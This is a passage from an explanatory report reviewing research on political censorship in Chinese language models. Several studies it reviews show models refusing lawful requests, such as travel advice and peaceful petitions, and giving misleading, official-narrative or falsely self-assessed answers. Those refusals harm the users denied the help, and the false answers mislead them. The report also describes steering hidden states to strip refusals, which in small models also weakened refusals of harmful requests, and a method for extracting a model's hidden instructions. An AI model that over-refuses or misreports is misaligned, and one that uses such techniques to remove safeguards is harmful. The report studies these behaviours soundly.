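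No intervention removed every falsehood. The fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model still contradicted a fifth of the reference facts more often than it stated them. Some contradictions are ordinary mistakes, since even GPT-4.1 mini contradicted at least one reference fact in about 4 percent of its answers. But that rate is far too low to explain why the fine-tuned model did so for a fifth of the facts.

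### Whether a model can recognise its own false answers

If a censored model has the facts, it should be able to use them to judge answers as well as write them. Casademunt and colleagues collected answers that the two Qwen3 models had given without any intervention, excluding those too mixed to be clearly truthful or untruthful. They then asked each model to assess its own answers in two ways. In the first, the answer was presented as another model's. In the second, the model had just given the answer, and the user asked whether it contained anything inaccurate or biased.

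They scored each method by balanced accuracy,

B = ½ (share of untruthful answers flagged + share of truthful answers passed),

which is 50 percent for a judge that guesses at random.

| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini as judge | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| Same model, answer presented as another model's | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Same model, asked about the answer it just gave | 75.3% | 34.4% |
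| Probe on hidden states | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Both models judged answers well when the answers seemed to be someone else's. When the smaller model's own answers were presented this way, it flagged 95.5 percent of the untruthful ones, though it also flagged 29 percent of the truthful ones. When the user asked it directly about the answer it had just given, it admitted a fault in only 20.5 percent of the untruthful answers but 51.6 percent of the truthful ones, so a person would have been right more often by believing the opposite of what it said.

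The contrast suggests that the training affected what the model says in its own voice more than its ability to evaluate a claim. However, when the answer appeared to be another model's, the question covered bias and evasion as well as accuracy, so a model could flag a stock passage of official praise because of its tone, without knowing which facts were missing.

A probe reads a model's internal activations instead of asking it questions. The researchers trained theirs on 306 pairs of conversations. In both conversations of a pair, the model made the same statement, for example that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, but the user had asked for accurate information in one and false information in the other. None of the statements concerned Chinese politics, yet the probe separated truthful from untruthful political answers better than chance for both models. For Qwen3-32B, however,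 it also wrongly flagged 43 percent of the truthful answers as untruthful.

Casademunt and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true, but their own validation results make that less certain. The statements in each pair were identical, so the probe could learn only the difference between being instructed to be accurate and being instructed to be inaccurate. On TruthfulQA, a standard set of questions about common misconceptions, the probe barely distinguished true answers from false ones, scoring 0.61 for the larger model and 0.53 for the smaller one, where 0.5 is chance. So it may have detected something like an intention to mislead, or an evasive manner, instead of the falsity of a particular claim.

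Probes with much more varied training data have since done better on the same 90 questions. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of probe on about 153,000 conversations. Roughly half contained a falsehood, usually one that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They applied the probes to political answers from six models. On all but the smallest model, every kind of probe ranked a randomly chosen false answer above a randomly chosen truthful one at least 98 percent of the time.

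This is stronger evidence than the earlier probe gave, because a probe trained on such a wide range of falsehoods is less likely to depend on one narrow cue. But the test was easy in one respect, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only answers that their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful. It left out the half-true and one-sided answers that make up much of political censorship.

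### What DeepSeek's reasoning contains and its answer omits

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a final answer, so researchers can look for material that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this for 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China. They asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue.

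Twelve topics produced neither reasoning nor an answer. In four of these cases DeepSeek's service returned an error message about risky content, which points to a filter on the company's servers, and in the other eight it returned a blank. For the rest, Qiu and colleagues computed a relevance score,

R = 100 × (topic words in the final answer) / (topic words in the reasoning).

The score was zero for 72 topics, about 11 percent. For these, the model discussed the topic in its reasoning but gave an answer that contained none of the topic's words. This happened more often with specific events than with general themes, and never with 20 comparison topics such as the blockage of the Suez Canal.

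The researchers also tried to find out what kind of material R1 leaves out. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company, and treated its reply as the answer to expect from that reasoning. R1's actual answers about events often lacked words found in the expected answers, including "fact" and "transparency". Its answers on general themes more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

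Counting words is a crude way to measure suppression. A model can discuss an event without naming it, or name it and say nothing of substance. More importantly, the topic words came from the question, so finding them in the reasoning shows only that the model processed the question, not that it had any factual knowledge of the event.

The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 has its own weakness because V3 received the reasoning as a new prompt and may sometimes have responded by reviewing it. The words most often missing from R1's real answers include "review", "dimension" and "suggestion", which would fit that explanation better than censorship. The 72 zero scores are reasonable evidence that R1 sometimes considers a sensitive subject and then answers about something else, but much weaker evidence that it holds back particular facts.

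Many censored replies contain no reasoning to examine. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected about 10,000 English prompts on subjects sensitive in China that R1 censored, after discarding those that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. R1 answered these prompts without reasoning first. About 97 percent of the replies were stock statements favourable to China, and the rest were open refusals. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, saw a 70-billion-weight version of R1 also skip its reasoning before refusals. Comparing reasoning with answers therefore misses some of the most complete suppression, and researchers have to examine the model's hidden states instead.

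### What users lose

The models in these tests retained most of the facts despite output-level suppression, but someone who asks a question once in ordinary words gets few of them. On the questions that Casademunt and colleagues selected, a single untreated answer from DeepSeek-R1-0528 stated 15 percent of the reference facts on average, compared with 82 percent for GPT-4.1 mini. Of DeepSeek's answers, 38 percent contradicted at least one reference fact and 16 percent were refusals. Asking again doesn't help most users, because they can't tell which of several conflicting answers is right unless they already know the facts.

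Refusals most hurt people who come to a chatbot for background information. As Pan and Xu point out, people who already know about a sensitive event may ask about it mainly to test the chatbot, and they lose little when it refuses. Censorship can also affect people with no interest in politics. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because there are inscriptions praising Mao Zedong nearby.

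Readers can see when a website is blocked, but a chatbot usually gives some reply, and they can mistake a stock statement or an invented biography for an ordinary answer. The effects also extend beyond China, since companies elsewhere build products on Chinese models and their customers may not know which model they are using.

Newer models vary widely. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that larger Qwen3.5 models produced fewer political falsehoods than smaller ones. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), an information operations benchmark, found that DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 percent of requests involving harmless claims but only 18 percent of those involving claims critical of China, which also appear in mainstream Western reporting. For ten of the nineteen models tested, Chinese and Western, the drop was less than 10 percentage points.

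## How suppression works inside the model

A censored model may still hold most of the facts about June 1989 but leave them out of its answers. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) divides suppression into three stages. First, the model detects the subject, meaning that its hidden states differ consistently between sensitive and ordinary questions. It then routes the subject to a policy, such as refusing, giving the official narrative or answering normally. Finally, it generates an answer that fits the policy.

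On this account, post-training mainly changes the middle stage. A pretrained model already distinguishes the Tiananmen crackdown from other events because people write about it in different words, and post-training teaches the model what to do when the subject comes up. Frank tested this on nine downloadable models of roughly 4 to 9 billion weights from five companies, four of them Chinese. The three stages fit the results, but nobody has observed them directly as separate parts of a model.

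### Why a perfect probe proves nothing

Frank took 24 questions on six sensitive subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and paired each question with a comparable one on another subject. A probe using the models' hidden states sorted all 48 questions into the correct group, in every model and at every layer tested.

This is weak evidence that the models have a special mechanism for political sensitivity, because the same kind of probe also separated questions about food from questions about technology without error. In Qwen3-8B, it even reproduced labels that Frank had shuffled at random, at every layer from the third onwards.

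The reason is geometrical. A probe needs a list of weights w such that

w·hᵢ = yᵢ for every question i,

where hᵢ is the hidden state for the question and yᵢ is its label, say +1 for sensitive and −1 for ordinary. A hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so this is a set of 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless some of the hidden states are exact combinations of others, a solution exists for any labels at all, including the results of 48 coin tosses. Three points on a sheet of paper behave in the same way. As long as they don't lie on one line, a straight cut can separate any one of them from the other two. The perfect score therefore reflects the number of dimensions and would be the same for any subject.

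As a better test, Frank trained the probe on five of the six subjects and tested it on the sixth. Probes trained on random labels scored about 50 percent on questions left out of the training, because random labels have no pattern that could carry over to new questions. With the real labels, average accuracy at the best layer was between 94 and 100 percent in eight models. A probe trained without any questions about Xinjiang usually grouped them with those about Tiananmen and Tibet, so the models must represent something that these subjects share.

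What the probe detects is less clear. All the sensitive questions concern Chinese politics and none of the others do, so the probe may respond to Chinese politics in general. The test sets were also tiny (two questions each for Hong Kong and COVID), and Frank chose the best layer after seeing the results. Over a fixed band of middle and late layers, average accuracy was only 79 percent for GLM-4, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and 83 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

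A model may also recognise a subject without knowing facts about it. It could classify a question about Charter 08 as sensitive without being able to say what the charter demanded. The evidence that censored models know such facts comes from the answers they give under changed conditions, and probes for the subject add little to it.

### One subject, several policies

At its best layer, Phi-4-mini distinguishes the sensitive subjects about as well as the Chinese models do, so detection alone can't explain censorship. Frank's best evidence for a separate routing stage is how differently the models respond. Human raters labeled four models' Chinese-language answers to 16 accusatory or provocative questions about Chinese politics. The table gives the percentage of answers with each label, and an answer could have more than one. Frank's term for the official narrative is "propaganda".

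| Model | Official narrative | Evasive | Wrong facts | Accurate | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B | 94 | 12 | 22 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 78 | 41 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-mini | 9 | 59 | 19 | 34 | 0 |
| Zhipu's GLM-4-9B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 88 | 12 |

Alibaba and Zhipu are subject to the same Chinese rules, yet one company's model nearly always gave the official narrative, while the other's was the most accurate of the four. The rules evidently gave developers considerable discretion, at least when these models came out.

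*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) also reports that models tended to refuse requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. These refusals don't seem to come from mistaking criticism for a call to action, because three models correctly classified 95 percent of such requests as not mobilising people. Models refused requests for help with organising people much more often, even when the activity was lawful, peaceful and supportive of the government. Qiu and colleagues observed a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, which most often left material from its reasoning out of its answers when a topic mentioned the government or contained mobilising language.

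The language of a question can also change whether a model refuses it. Zhipu's reasoning model GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's English questions, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused three of the 16 Chinese questions, on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Given its English answers, ignorance can't explain those refusals. Qwen3-8B refused 12.5 percent of the questions in English and 25 percent in Chinese, but that comparison is weaker because the English set included neutral questions and the Chinese set had only hostile ones. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini also went from no refusals in English to three in Chinese, so Chinese regulation can't account for the whole difference.

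### From refusal to the official narrative

Frank had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the Chinese-language answers from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts). The scores below exclude refusals.

| Model | Released | Refusals (of 16) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
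| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

The refusal rate fell from 25 percent in Qwen3-8B to zero in Qwen3.5, while the score rose to the maximum. An audit that counted only refusals would therefore find nothing wrong with Qwen3.5. On matched questions about Western events, such as the National Guard's killing of four students at Kent State University in 1970, all the models scored about 1.

This change is probably worse for users, because a fluent official account is harder to recognise as censorship than a refusal. The timing fits the limit on refusals in the Chinese national standard, in force since November 2025, but we can't conclude from the timing alone that the standard caused the change.

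The trend also rests on 16 questions per model, and refusals rose before they fell. Two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short stock statements that Gemini tagged as resembling refusals. Frank did not check the score of 5.00 against human ratings. In a related task, Gemini labelled 43 of 96 answers as evasive in the Chinese government's favour, but a human rater agreed on only 14. That suggests the scores are inflated, although Gemini did give low scores on Western events.

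The direction of the shift is more believable than its size. Small samples had already misled Frank once in the same project. With eight questions per model, Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared to have a gap of 88 percentage points between its treatment of Chinese and Western subjects. With 32 questions, the gap was 9 points. The two Qwen3.5 models in the table are also small, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found fewer political falsehoods in larger models.

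### What changes when the political signal changes

To test whether the detected subject causes the censorship, Frank calculated a political direction v, the unit vector pointing from the average hidden state for ordinary questions to the average for sensitive ones. Frank then altered the hidden states of four models along v while they generated answers.

Frank pooled the results for three of them, GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini. Accurate answers rose from 15 of 32 (46.9 percent) to 17 of 32 (53.1 percent). Partly factual answers also rose by two, evasive ones fell by two, and false or empty ones fell by one. Frank concludes that most models simply answer the question once the censorship is gone, but two more accurate answers are weak evidence for that. These models also had little censorship to remove, since nearly half of their answers were already accurate and one of the three is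 American.

None of the 32 answers named the wrong event, which shows that the alteration did little harm to the facts in these models. The result is weaker evidence for routing. Under Frank's definition, a change in behaviour points to routing if the intervention leaves detection intact. But v is the direction that separates sensitive subjects from ordinary ones, so altering the hidden states along it interferes with detection.

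### Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen

The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but still did not answer truthfully. It wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and about Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao's brief invitation in the 1950s to criticise the Communist Party. Frank repeated the experiment with a safety direction, the difference between hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. The table shows the percentage of answers of each kind.

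| Answer | Political direction altered (96 answers) | Safety direction altered (48 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39 | 0 |
| Wrong date | 20 | 6 |
| Generic filler that loses the subject | 14 | 2 |
| Garbled text | 19 | 15 |
| Refusal | 0 | 35 |
| Evasion | 1 | 23 |
| Partly factual | 0 | 13 |
| Accurate | 1 | 0 |

According to Frank's text, 72 percent of the answers had a wrong event or date, but those two categories add up to only 59 percent. The higher figure fits if it also includes the generic filler.

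Frank attributes the false answers to entanglement, meaning that the direction that marks a subject as sensitive in Qwen3-8B also carries facts about it, such as the country, the year and who took part. On this view, removing the mark also removes those facts. If this is right, a developer who tried to delete a sensitive concept from such a model could also delete much of the history around it.

However, the intervention did more than remove the direction. Frank multiplied the subtracted part by a strength α:

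h′ = h − α(h·v)v.

Since v has length one, the position of the altered hidden state along v is

h′·v = (1 − α)(h·v).

The resulting position along v is zero only when α = 1. At α = 2, the hidden state is as far along v as before, but in the opposite direction. Frank used strengths of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 on Qwen3-8B. At those strengths, a position of 10 along v would become −10, −40, −70, −110 and −190.

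These changes can be very large. If the part of a hidden state along v is a tenth as long as the whole, then at α = 20 the altered state would be more than twice as long as the original, and nearly four fifths of its squared length would lie along the reversed direction. The later layers probably never received anything like it in training. Frank reports that most refusals remained at α = 2, that none remained at 8, and that the text became incoherent at 20. The garbled answers in both columns also suggest that some of the changes were too strong.

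The way Frank constructed v suggests another explanation. Because v points from comparable questions on other subjects towards the sensitive ones, reversing it pushes the model away from Tiananmen and towards other subjects. A strong push could make the model represent a question about a famous act of violence in China as something more like a question about one elsewhere. Pearl Harbor would then be a reasonable answer to that altered question, and the facts about Tiananmen could still be in the weights.

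The safety direction provides the main evidence that the strength of the push alone does not explain the wrong events. Altering the hidden states along it produced no wrong events in 48 answers, though only about ten of those were readable attempts to respond. With the political direction, about half of such attempts named a wrong event, so ten in a row without one would be unlikely by chance. Pushing the hidden states in just any direction therefore does not make Qwen3-8B name Pearl Harbor.

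But the same value of α can give pushes of different sizes, because the hidden state moves by α|h·v|. A question about Tiananmen presumably lies much further along a direction built from similar questions than along one built from requests for help with violence or hacking. The safety push also changed the model's behaviour less. After it, 58 percent of the answers were still refusals or evasions, and none were accurate. Frank used the other controls (sentiment, formality and random directions) to test whether refusals changed, so they can't show whether a push of equal size would make the model describe false events.

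Other research suggests that researchers can weaken Qwen3-8B's censorship without such damage. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared the model with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used a crosscoder, which describes the hidden states of two models with a single list of features, and reserved some features for each model. One feature reserved for Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese government's positions. When they turned this feature down, Qwen gave a more truthful answer about Tiananmen instead of refusing, and its answers to 30 sensitive questions remained coherent.

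This makes it more likely that Frank's choice of direction and strength contributed to the false answers, but it isn't conclusive. The judge, Claude Opus 4.1, rated coherence and agreement with the government but not factual accuracy, so a fluent account of the wrong event might have scored well on both.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they turned it down, the model tried to reproduce the text but mostly invented passages. So a model that stops refusing and answers falsely may never have learned the material. That probably doesn't explain the false answers about Tiananmen, because a related Qwen3 model of similar size recovered many facts after honesty fine-tuning.

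A cleaner experiment would use α = 1, count wrong events at each strength, and compare them with the effects of equally large pushes in other directions. If wrong events appeared as soon as the refusals stopped, well before the text became garbled, entanglement would be the better explanation. Frank reran the experiment with fresh questions and found almost no refusals after the alteration, but the model had not refused any of those questions beforehand. For now, the Pearl Harbor answers show that a crude intervention can make a model lose track of a subject, but they are weak evidence that Alibaba's training tied the facts to the censorship.

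### A gate and its amplifiers

In the later paper *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the components that carry out the routing. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, small components that select earlier tokens and copy information from them into the current hidden state. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 of them. Frank took 120 pairs of questions, each pair with one sensitive and one ordinary, and swapped the activity of a single head between the two. A head helps start the routing if inserting its activity from the ordinary question makes a normal answer to the sensitive one more likely, and the reverse swap makes a normal answer to the ordinary one less likely.

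Of the ten heads tested this way, one in a middle layer fitted best. It attends mainly to the sensitive word in a sensitive question, but to punctuation in an ordinary question with the same grammar. Frank calls this head a "gate" and the later heads that strengthen the signal towards refusal "amplifiers". When Frank switched off the gate, five of the six later heads tested contributed less. In a check on 20 pairs, switching off the gate reduced the later signal by 10.5 percent on average, compared with 3.9 percent for random heads at similar depths.

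The gate sits just after the layers where the detection signal forms, so this is closer to evidence of routing than the earlier ablation was. But swapping the gate's activity closed only about 1 percent of the gap between the sensitive and ordinary questions. Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B have a similar arrangement in different places, and a single head has little effect there too. Phi-4-mini normally refused all 33 harmful requests in a test, and it still refused 32 with its gate disabled. Intervening on ten heads spread over several layers reduced refusals to 8. A broad intervention on Gemma changed almost nothing.

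Frank's map also covers only refusal. Of the 15 political subjects Frank tested on Qwen3-8B, only Tiananmen consistently produced refusals (8 out of 8), and the 112 questions on the other subjects produced one refusal in total. The experiments provide little evidence about how a model comes to produce the official narrative, which is what the newer Qwen models mostly do.

### Skipped reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 often answers sensitive questions without the written reasoning it normally produces first. Cyberey and Evans (2025) examined this in *Steering the CensorShip*, using three smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. The models skipped their reasoning on 60 to 75 percent of 1,455 prompts sensitive in China, compared with 2 to 5 percent of prompts asking for harmful help and 2 to 3 percent of harmless prompts.

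Nearly all refusals of sensitive prompts came without reasoning. But in a third or more of all cases, the model skipped its reasoning and still gave an answer, often close to the government's position.

A model either starts or skips its reasoning at the beginning of a reply. Cyberey and Evans found a direction in the hidden states that closely tracks which it does. Shifting the 7-billion-parameter model's hidden states along this direction, away from skipping, brought the reasoning back. So before the model writes anything about the subject, its hidden states already encode whether it will reason.

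The answers that followed varied in quality. In an example on the project page of *Steering the CensorShip*, both versions of the model were asked what happened in China on June 4, 1989. The unaltered model refused to answer, while the altered one described pro-democracy demonstrations by students and workers, tanks and deaths. A single direction is very unlikely to have supplied those details, so the model must have had some of the facts. But it also said the protests began that day, when they had begun in April, and it mentioned rubber bullets but not live fire.

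In another example, the prompt was a request for arguments that Taiwan should break away from China. Unaltered, the model recited the official position. After a moderate push, it reasoned at length but still concluded that Taiwan had been Chinese since ancient times. After a stronger push, it argued for independence, and its reasoning included the claim that Taiwan had been internationally recognized as an independent nation in 1971. In fact, that was the year the United Nations gave China's seat to Beijing and expelled Taipei's representatives.

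Cyberey and Evans take such examples as evidence that the model contains information about the subjects it avoids. This is reasonable for the 1989 protests, because whether they happened is a matter of fact. On a contested concept such as Taiwan's status, the model's answer changed with the strength of the push, and it is hard to tell which of the three answers, if any, reflects what the model represents as true.

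### Whether political and safety refusals share machinery

A chatbot may use the same words to decline a question about Tiananmen and a request for bomb-making instructions. If the same mechanism produces both refusals, changing one will probably change the other.

Frank compared the political direction with the safety direction in five models by measuring the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In four of the models, the cosine was close to zero throughout, at about 0.05 in Qwen3-8B. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so 0.05 is close to what unrelated directions would give. In GLM-4's early layers the cosine was 0.93, but it fell to 0.16 when Frank calculated the political direction from a broader set of questions.

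Perpendicular directions can still affect the same behaviour, because later layers can use both. Frank reports that altering the safety direction in Qwen3-8B also weakened its political censorship, though most of the answers in the table above were still refusals or evasions.

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025), in *Refusal Steering*, tested the behaviour more directly by altering the hidden states of three Qwen models to reduce political refusals. They also counted answers that repeated official narratives or changed the subject as refusals. After altering each model, they checked whether it still refused 100 harmful requests.

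| Model | Political refusals, before and after | Refusals of harmful requests, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion weights | 92% → 24% | 99% → 99% |
| 4 billion, with reasoning | 81% → 35% | 98% → 78% |
| 4 billion, without reasoning | 89% → 33% | 99% → 55% |

García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that the large model represents the two kinds of refusal separately, while the small models combine them. The large model also has a different architecture, so size may not be the only reason. The result also depended on how the direction was calculated, as other methods lowered the large model's refusal rate on harmful requests to between 81 and 92 percent. The researchers did not measure whether the new political answers were accurate.

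American models can react to the political content of a prompt itself. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, used political prompts and non-political prompts on taboo subjects to define the concept of politics, then erased it from the hidden states of two American models. Refusals of politically sensitive prompts fell from 63 to 15 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21 to 9 percent in OLMo 7B. Erasing politics should have made little difference if the models had been responding only to harm. However, some of the drop may come from damage to the models. The refusal rate leaves out nonsensical answers, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, stopped working completely after the same treatment.

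The DeepSeek models that Cyberey and Evans studied are the clearest case of political censorship working separately from the refusal of harmful requests, since they rarely skip their reasoning when a request is harmful but not political. In other models, the overlap between the two seems to vary. Where they do overlap, as in the small Qwen models, someone who removes the political censorship, for instance to use the model outside China, may also remove part of its protection against dangerous requests.

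## Errors on similar questions that no rule covers

A model that has learned to treat certain subjects differently has to identify them from the wording of each question. If it mistakes another question for one about those subjects, the user gets a refusal or an official narrative on something that no government asked anyone to restrict.

### Kosovo as Chinese territory

In *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)* (2026), the researcher s314 tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B on 200 prompts in four classes, including political questions about countries other than China as controls. The model answered most of these controls factually, but it called Kosovo an integral part of China's territory and refused a question about self-immolation protests in the Arab Spring.

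The Kosovo answer serves no Chinese interest. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, and China sides with Serbia. The refusal is a less clear example, because Chinese censors blocked some searches about the Arab uprisings in 2011 and Alibaba may have had that censorship in mind. Still, both subjects resemble censored ones. People argue about Kosovo's statehood in much the same terms as Taiwan's, and many Tibetans have set themselves on fire in protest against Chinese rule.

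The explanation that s314 proposes is a graded detector that responds to the form of a question. A simple way to write this down is to give each question a score s, its position along the direction for political sensitivity, and let the chance of a censored answer rise with the score:

p = σ(a(s − t)).

Here σ is the same function as in a probe, t is the score at which a censored answer becomes as likely as a normal one, and a sets how sharply the chance of a censored answer rises around t. A question about Taiwan's status scores far above t, and one about Belgian railways scores far below it. A question about Kosovo's status could score just above t because its form is similar to that of the Taiwan question. The model would then give the answer it learned for disputed territories and say that Kosovo belongs to China.

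When s314 weakened the signal inside the model, it gave factual answers again. Weakening a signal can't add facts to a model, so the model must have had them already. In Frank's experiment on the older Qwen3-8B, however, altering the political direction produced answers about the wrong events. The two models may store these subjects differently, or the interventions may have differed in strength.

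The base version of Qwen3.5-9B also had the facts about the censored subjects. It continued plain text accurately on all of them, including the Tiananmen crackdown, the man who stood in front of the tanks, and the allegation that China harvests organs from Falun Gong prisoners. The post also describes these answers as "Western-framed", which is not the same as accurate, and the Chinese government denies the organ harvesting. For Tiananmen, though, the base model's accurate answers are good evidence that the chatbot's false ones don't come from gaps in pretraining.

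One person did all this work and wrote it up with AI help. When readers on the forum Hacker News complained that the post read like machine-written text, s314 replied that a language model had turned the raw results into the post over several prompts, and that the finished text matched the experimental outputs. Nobody seems to have published a replication. The two errors show that a model can apply a censored answer to the wrong country, but they are little evidence of how often this happens.

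### Refusal by resemblance

Research on ordinary safety training independently supports the idea of a graded detector. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trained models to refuse harmful requests and then tested them on harmless questions that kept some of the wording. One harmful request was how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. The closest harmless version was how to get documents out of a filing cabinet legally and securely, and the most distant was how to obtain documents safely from an office.

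The table gives the percentage of harmless questions that a version of Llama 3 refused. During training, refusals had a fifth of the weight and ordinary helpful answers had the rest.

| Harmless question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed, other wording kept | 3.6 | 71.4 |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2 | 70.6 |
| Some details dropped | 3.2 | 64.3 |
| Only the general purpose left | 2.0 | 45.4 |

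The refusal rate falls as the wording moves away from the training example, as the formula above predicts. Xue and colleagues also found that, among ordinary harmless prompts, those Llama 2 refused had hidden states closer to those of the reworded training examples than the prompts it answered did. This is a correlation, and the training data concerned crime and other harms, so the finding supports s314's mechanism in general but doesn't confirm it for politics.

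### The same questions about other countries

The Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank in Bratislava, ran a larger test of political spillover. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries, not including China, and separately about Taiwan. The questions ranged from food and geography to press freedom and political opposition. Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far material about China had displaced the country in question.

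When asked how Australia views the international order, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised China's foreign policy under the Communist Party. Claude gave a score of 2 or 3 to just under a tenth of all answers in English, and about two thirds of those were almost entirely about something other than the country in the question. The table shows the percentage of such answers on the ten most affected topics.

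| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41 | 83 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35 | 75 |
| GLM-5 | 8 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | about 14 | about 14 |

All four models did badly on a question about each country's policy on Taiwan, but Chinese rules do touch on Taiwan, so those errors are not really spillover. A question about how a foreign government treats its own opposition is a better test. On that question, Kimi changed the subject to China in 69 percent of its English answers and DeepSeek in 19 percent. The four models together did so in 23 percent of English answers and 65 percent of Mandarin answers.

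The topic of a question affected the answer much more than the country it concerned. Friendly and hostile governments got similar treatment, and answers about culture or geography showed no political distortion except when the question was about Taiwan. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen's answer began with the statement that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

CEIAS asked each question once per language and did not check whether the answers were factually correct. It also reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes questions on to various hosting companies. These companies may add their own system prompts, so some of the diversions may come from those prompts and not from post-training.

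In another case, a model took the official tone on questions about China but not on questions about other countries. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes a technique for making Qwen3 write out the instructions it follows in its reasoning. For a question about China, these included "Keep the answer positive and constructive". According to CEIAS, the same technique produced instructions to be neutral and objective for questions about the United States, Kenya or Belgium.

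A model can also refuse political requests because it is cautious about politics in general, rather than because censorship has spread. In *InfoOps Bench*, one such model, Claude Opus 5, complied with only 70 percent of requests involving harmless political claims, but with 83 percent of those involving claims critical of China.

### Refusing requests that the model can tell apart

A model might refuse too much because it can't distinguish what is restricted from similar things that aren't. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, published in September 2026, tests this for protest and criticism. The researchers wrote 216 lawful, peaceful requests about 18 policies in the voice of ordinary citizens. Half asked for help organising people, for example in a petition drive or a strike, and half asked for help with solitary work such as an opinion piece. Half supported the government and half opposed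 it. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the cities and the government named, which were Chinese, foreign or fictional.

| Developers | Refusals, China (%) | Refusals, foreign democracy (%) | Refusals, fictional place (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1 | 24.0 | 28.5 |
| Four American models | 22.9 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Kimi K2.6 drew up a plan for a petition in Canada but refused to do the same for China and pointed the user to official channels. The restriction is therefore strongest for requests about China, but Chinese models also refuse some requests about other countries. ByteDance's Doubao accounts for most of these refusals, at 61 percent, while the other three Chinese models refused between 11 and 13 percent.

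The study bases its standard for what the Chinese state permits on earlier research on social media, which found that censors often left criticism of the government alone but deleted posts that could bring people together. By that standard, the Chinese models should help a citizen write an opinion piece criticising the government, but they refused 42 percent of such requests. They refused 66 percent of requests to organise people against the government and 54 percent of requests to organise people in support of it.

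The 42 percent refusal rate combines requests about China, foreign governments and fictional ones. The four models together refused 90 of 216 requests. Only 72 of the 216 requests were about China, so even if the models refused all of those, they also refused at least 18 of the 144 critical requests about foreign or fictional governments.

The researchers then gave the Chinese models the same requests in Chinese and asked them only to label each one as mobilising people or not. DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi correctly labelled 99.8 percent of the requests to organise people and 95.2 percent of the others. The second figure covers both supportive and critical texts, but even if all the mistakes had been on critical texts, the models would still have labelled 90 percent of those correctly.

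DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi nonetheless refused about a fifth of the requests that they themselves had labelled as not mobilising anyone. The shares were 35, 18 and 8 percent respectively. This suggests that the refusals come from the policy the models learned rather than a missing ability, because a model that couldn't tell an opinion piece from a strike would have mislabelled many of these requests too. Doubao fits this pattern less clearly, because it often refused to label the requests at all. When asked to label each of the 36 requests about organising people in China twice, in different words, it refused 61 of 72 times. It labelled every comparable request about apolitical events such as a charity book drive.

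The labelling test was easy because the requests to organise people were explicit, and the researchers set the correct labels themselves. The comparison is also between labels given in Chinese and refusals in English. A model's ability to draw a distinction when asked doesn't prove that it uses that distinction in choosing how to respond to a request.

Calling some of these answers "over-refusal" is also debatable, because the Interim Measures ban harming the nation's image and contain no exemption for criticism. A company could read that ban as covering a critical opinion piece about Beijing, though hardly one about Lisbon.

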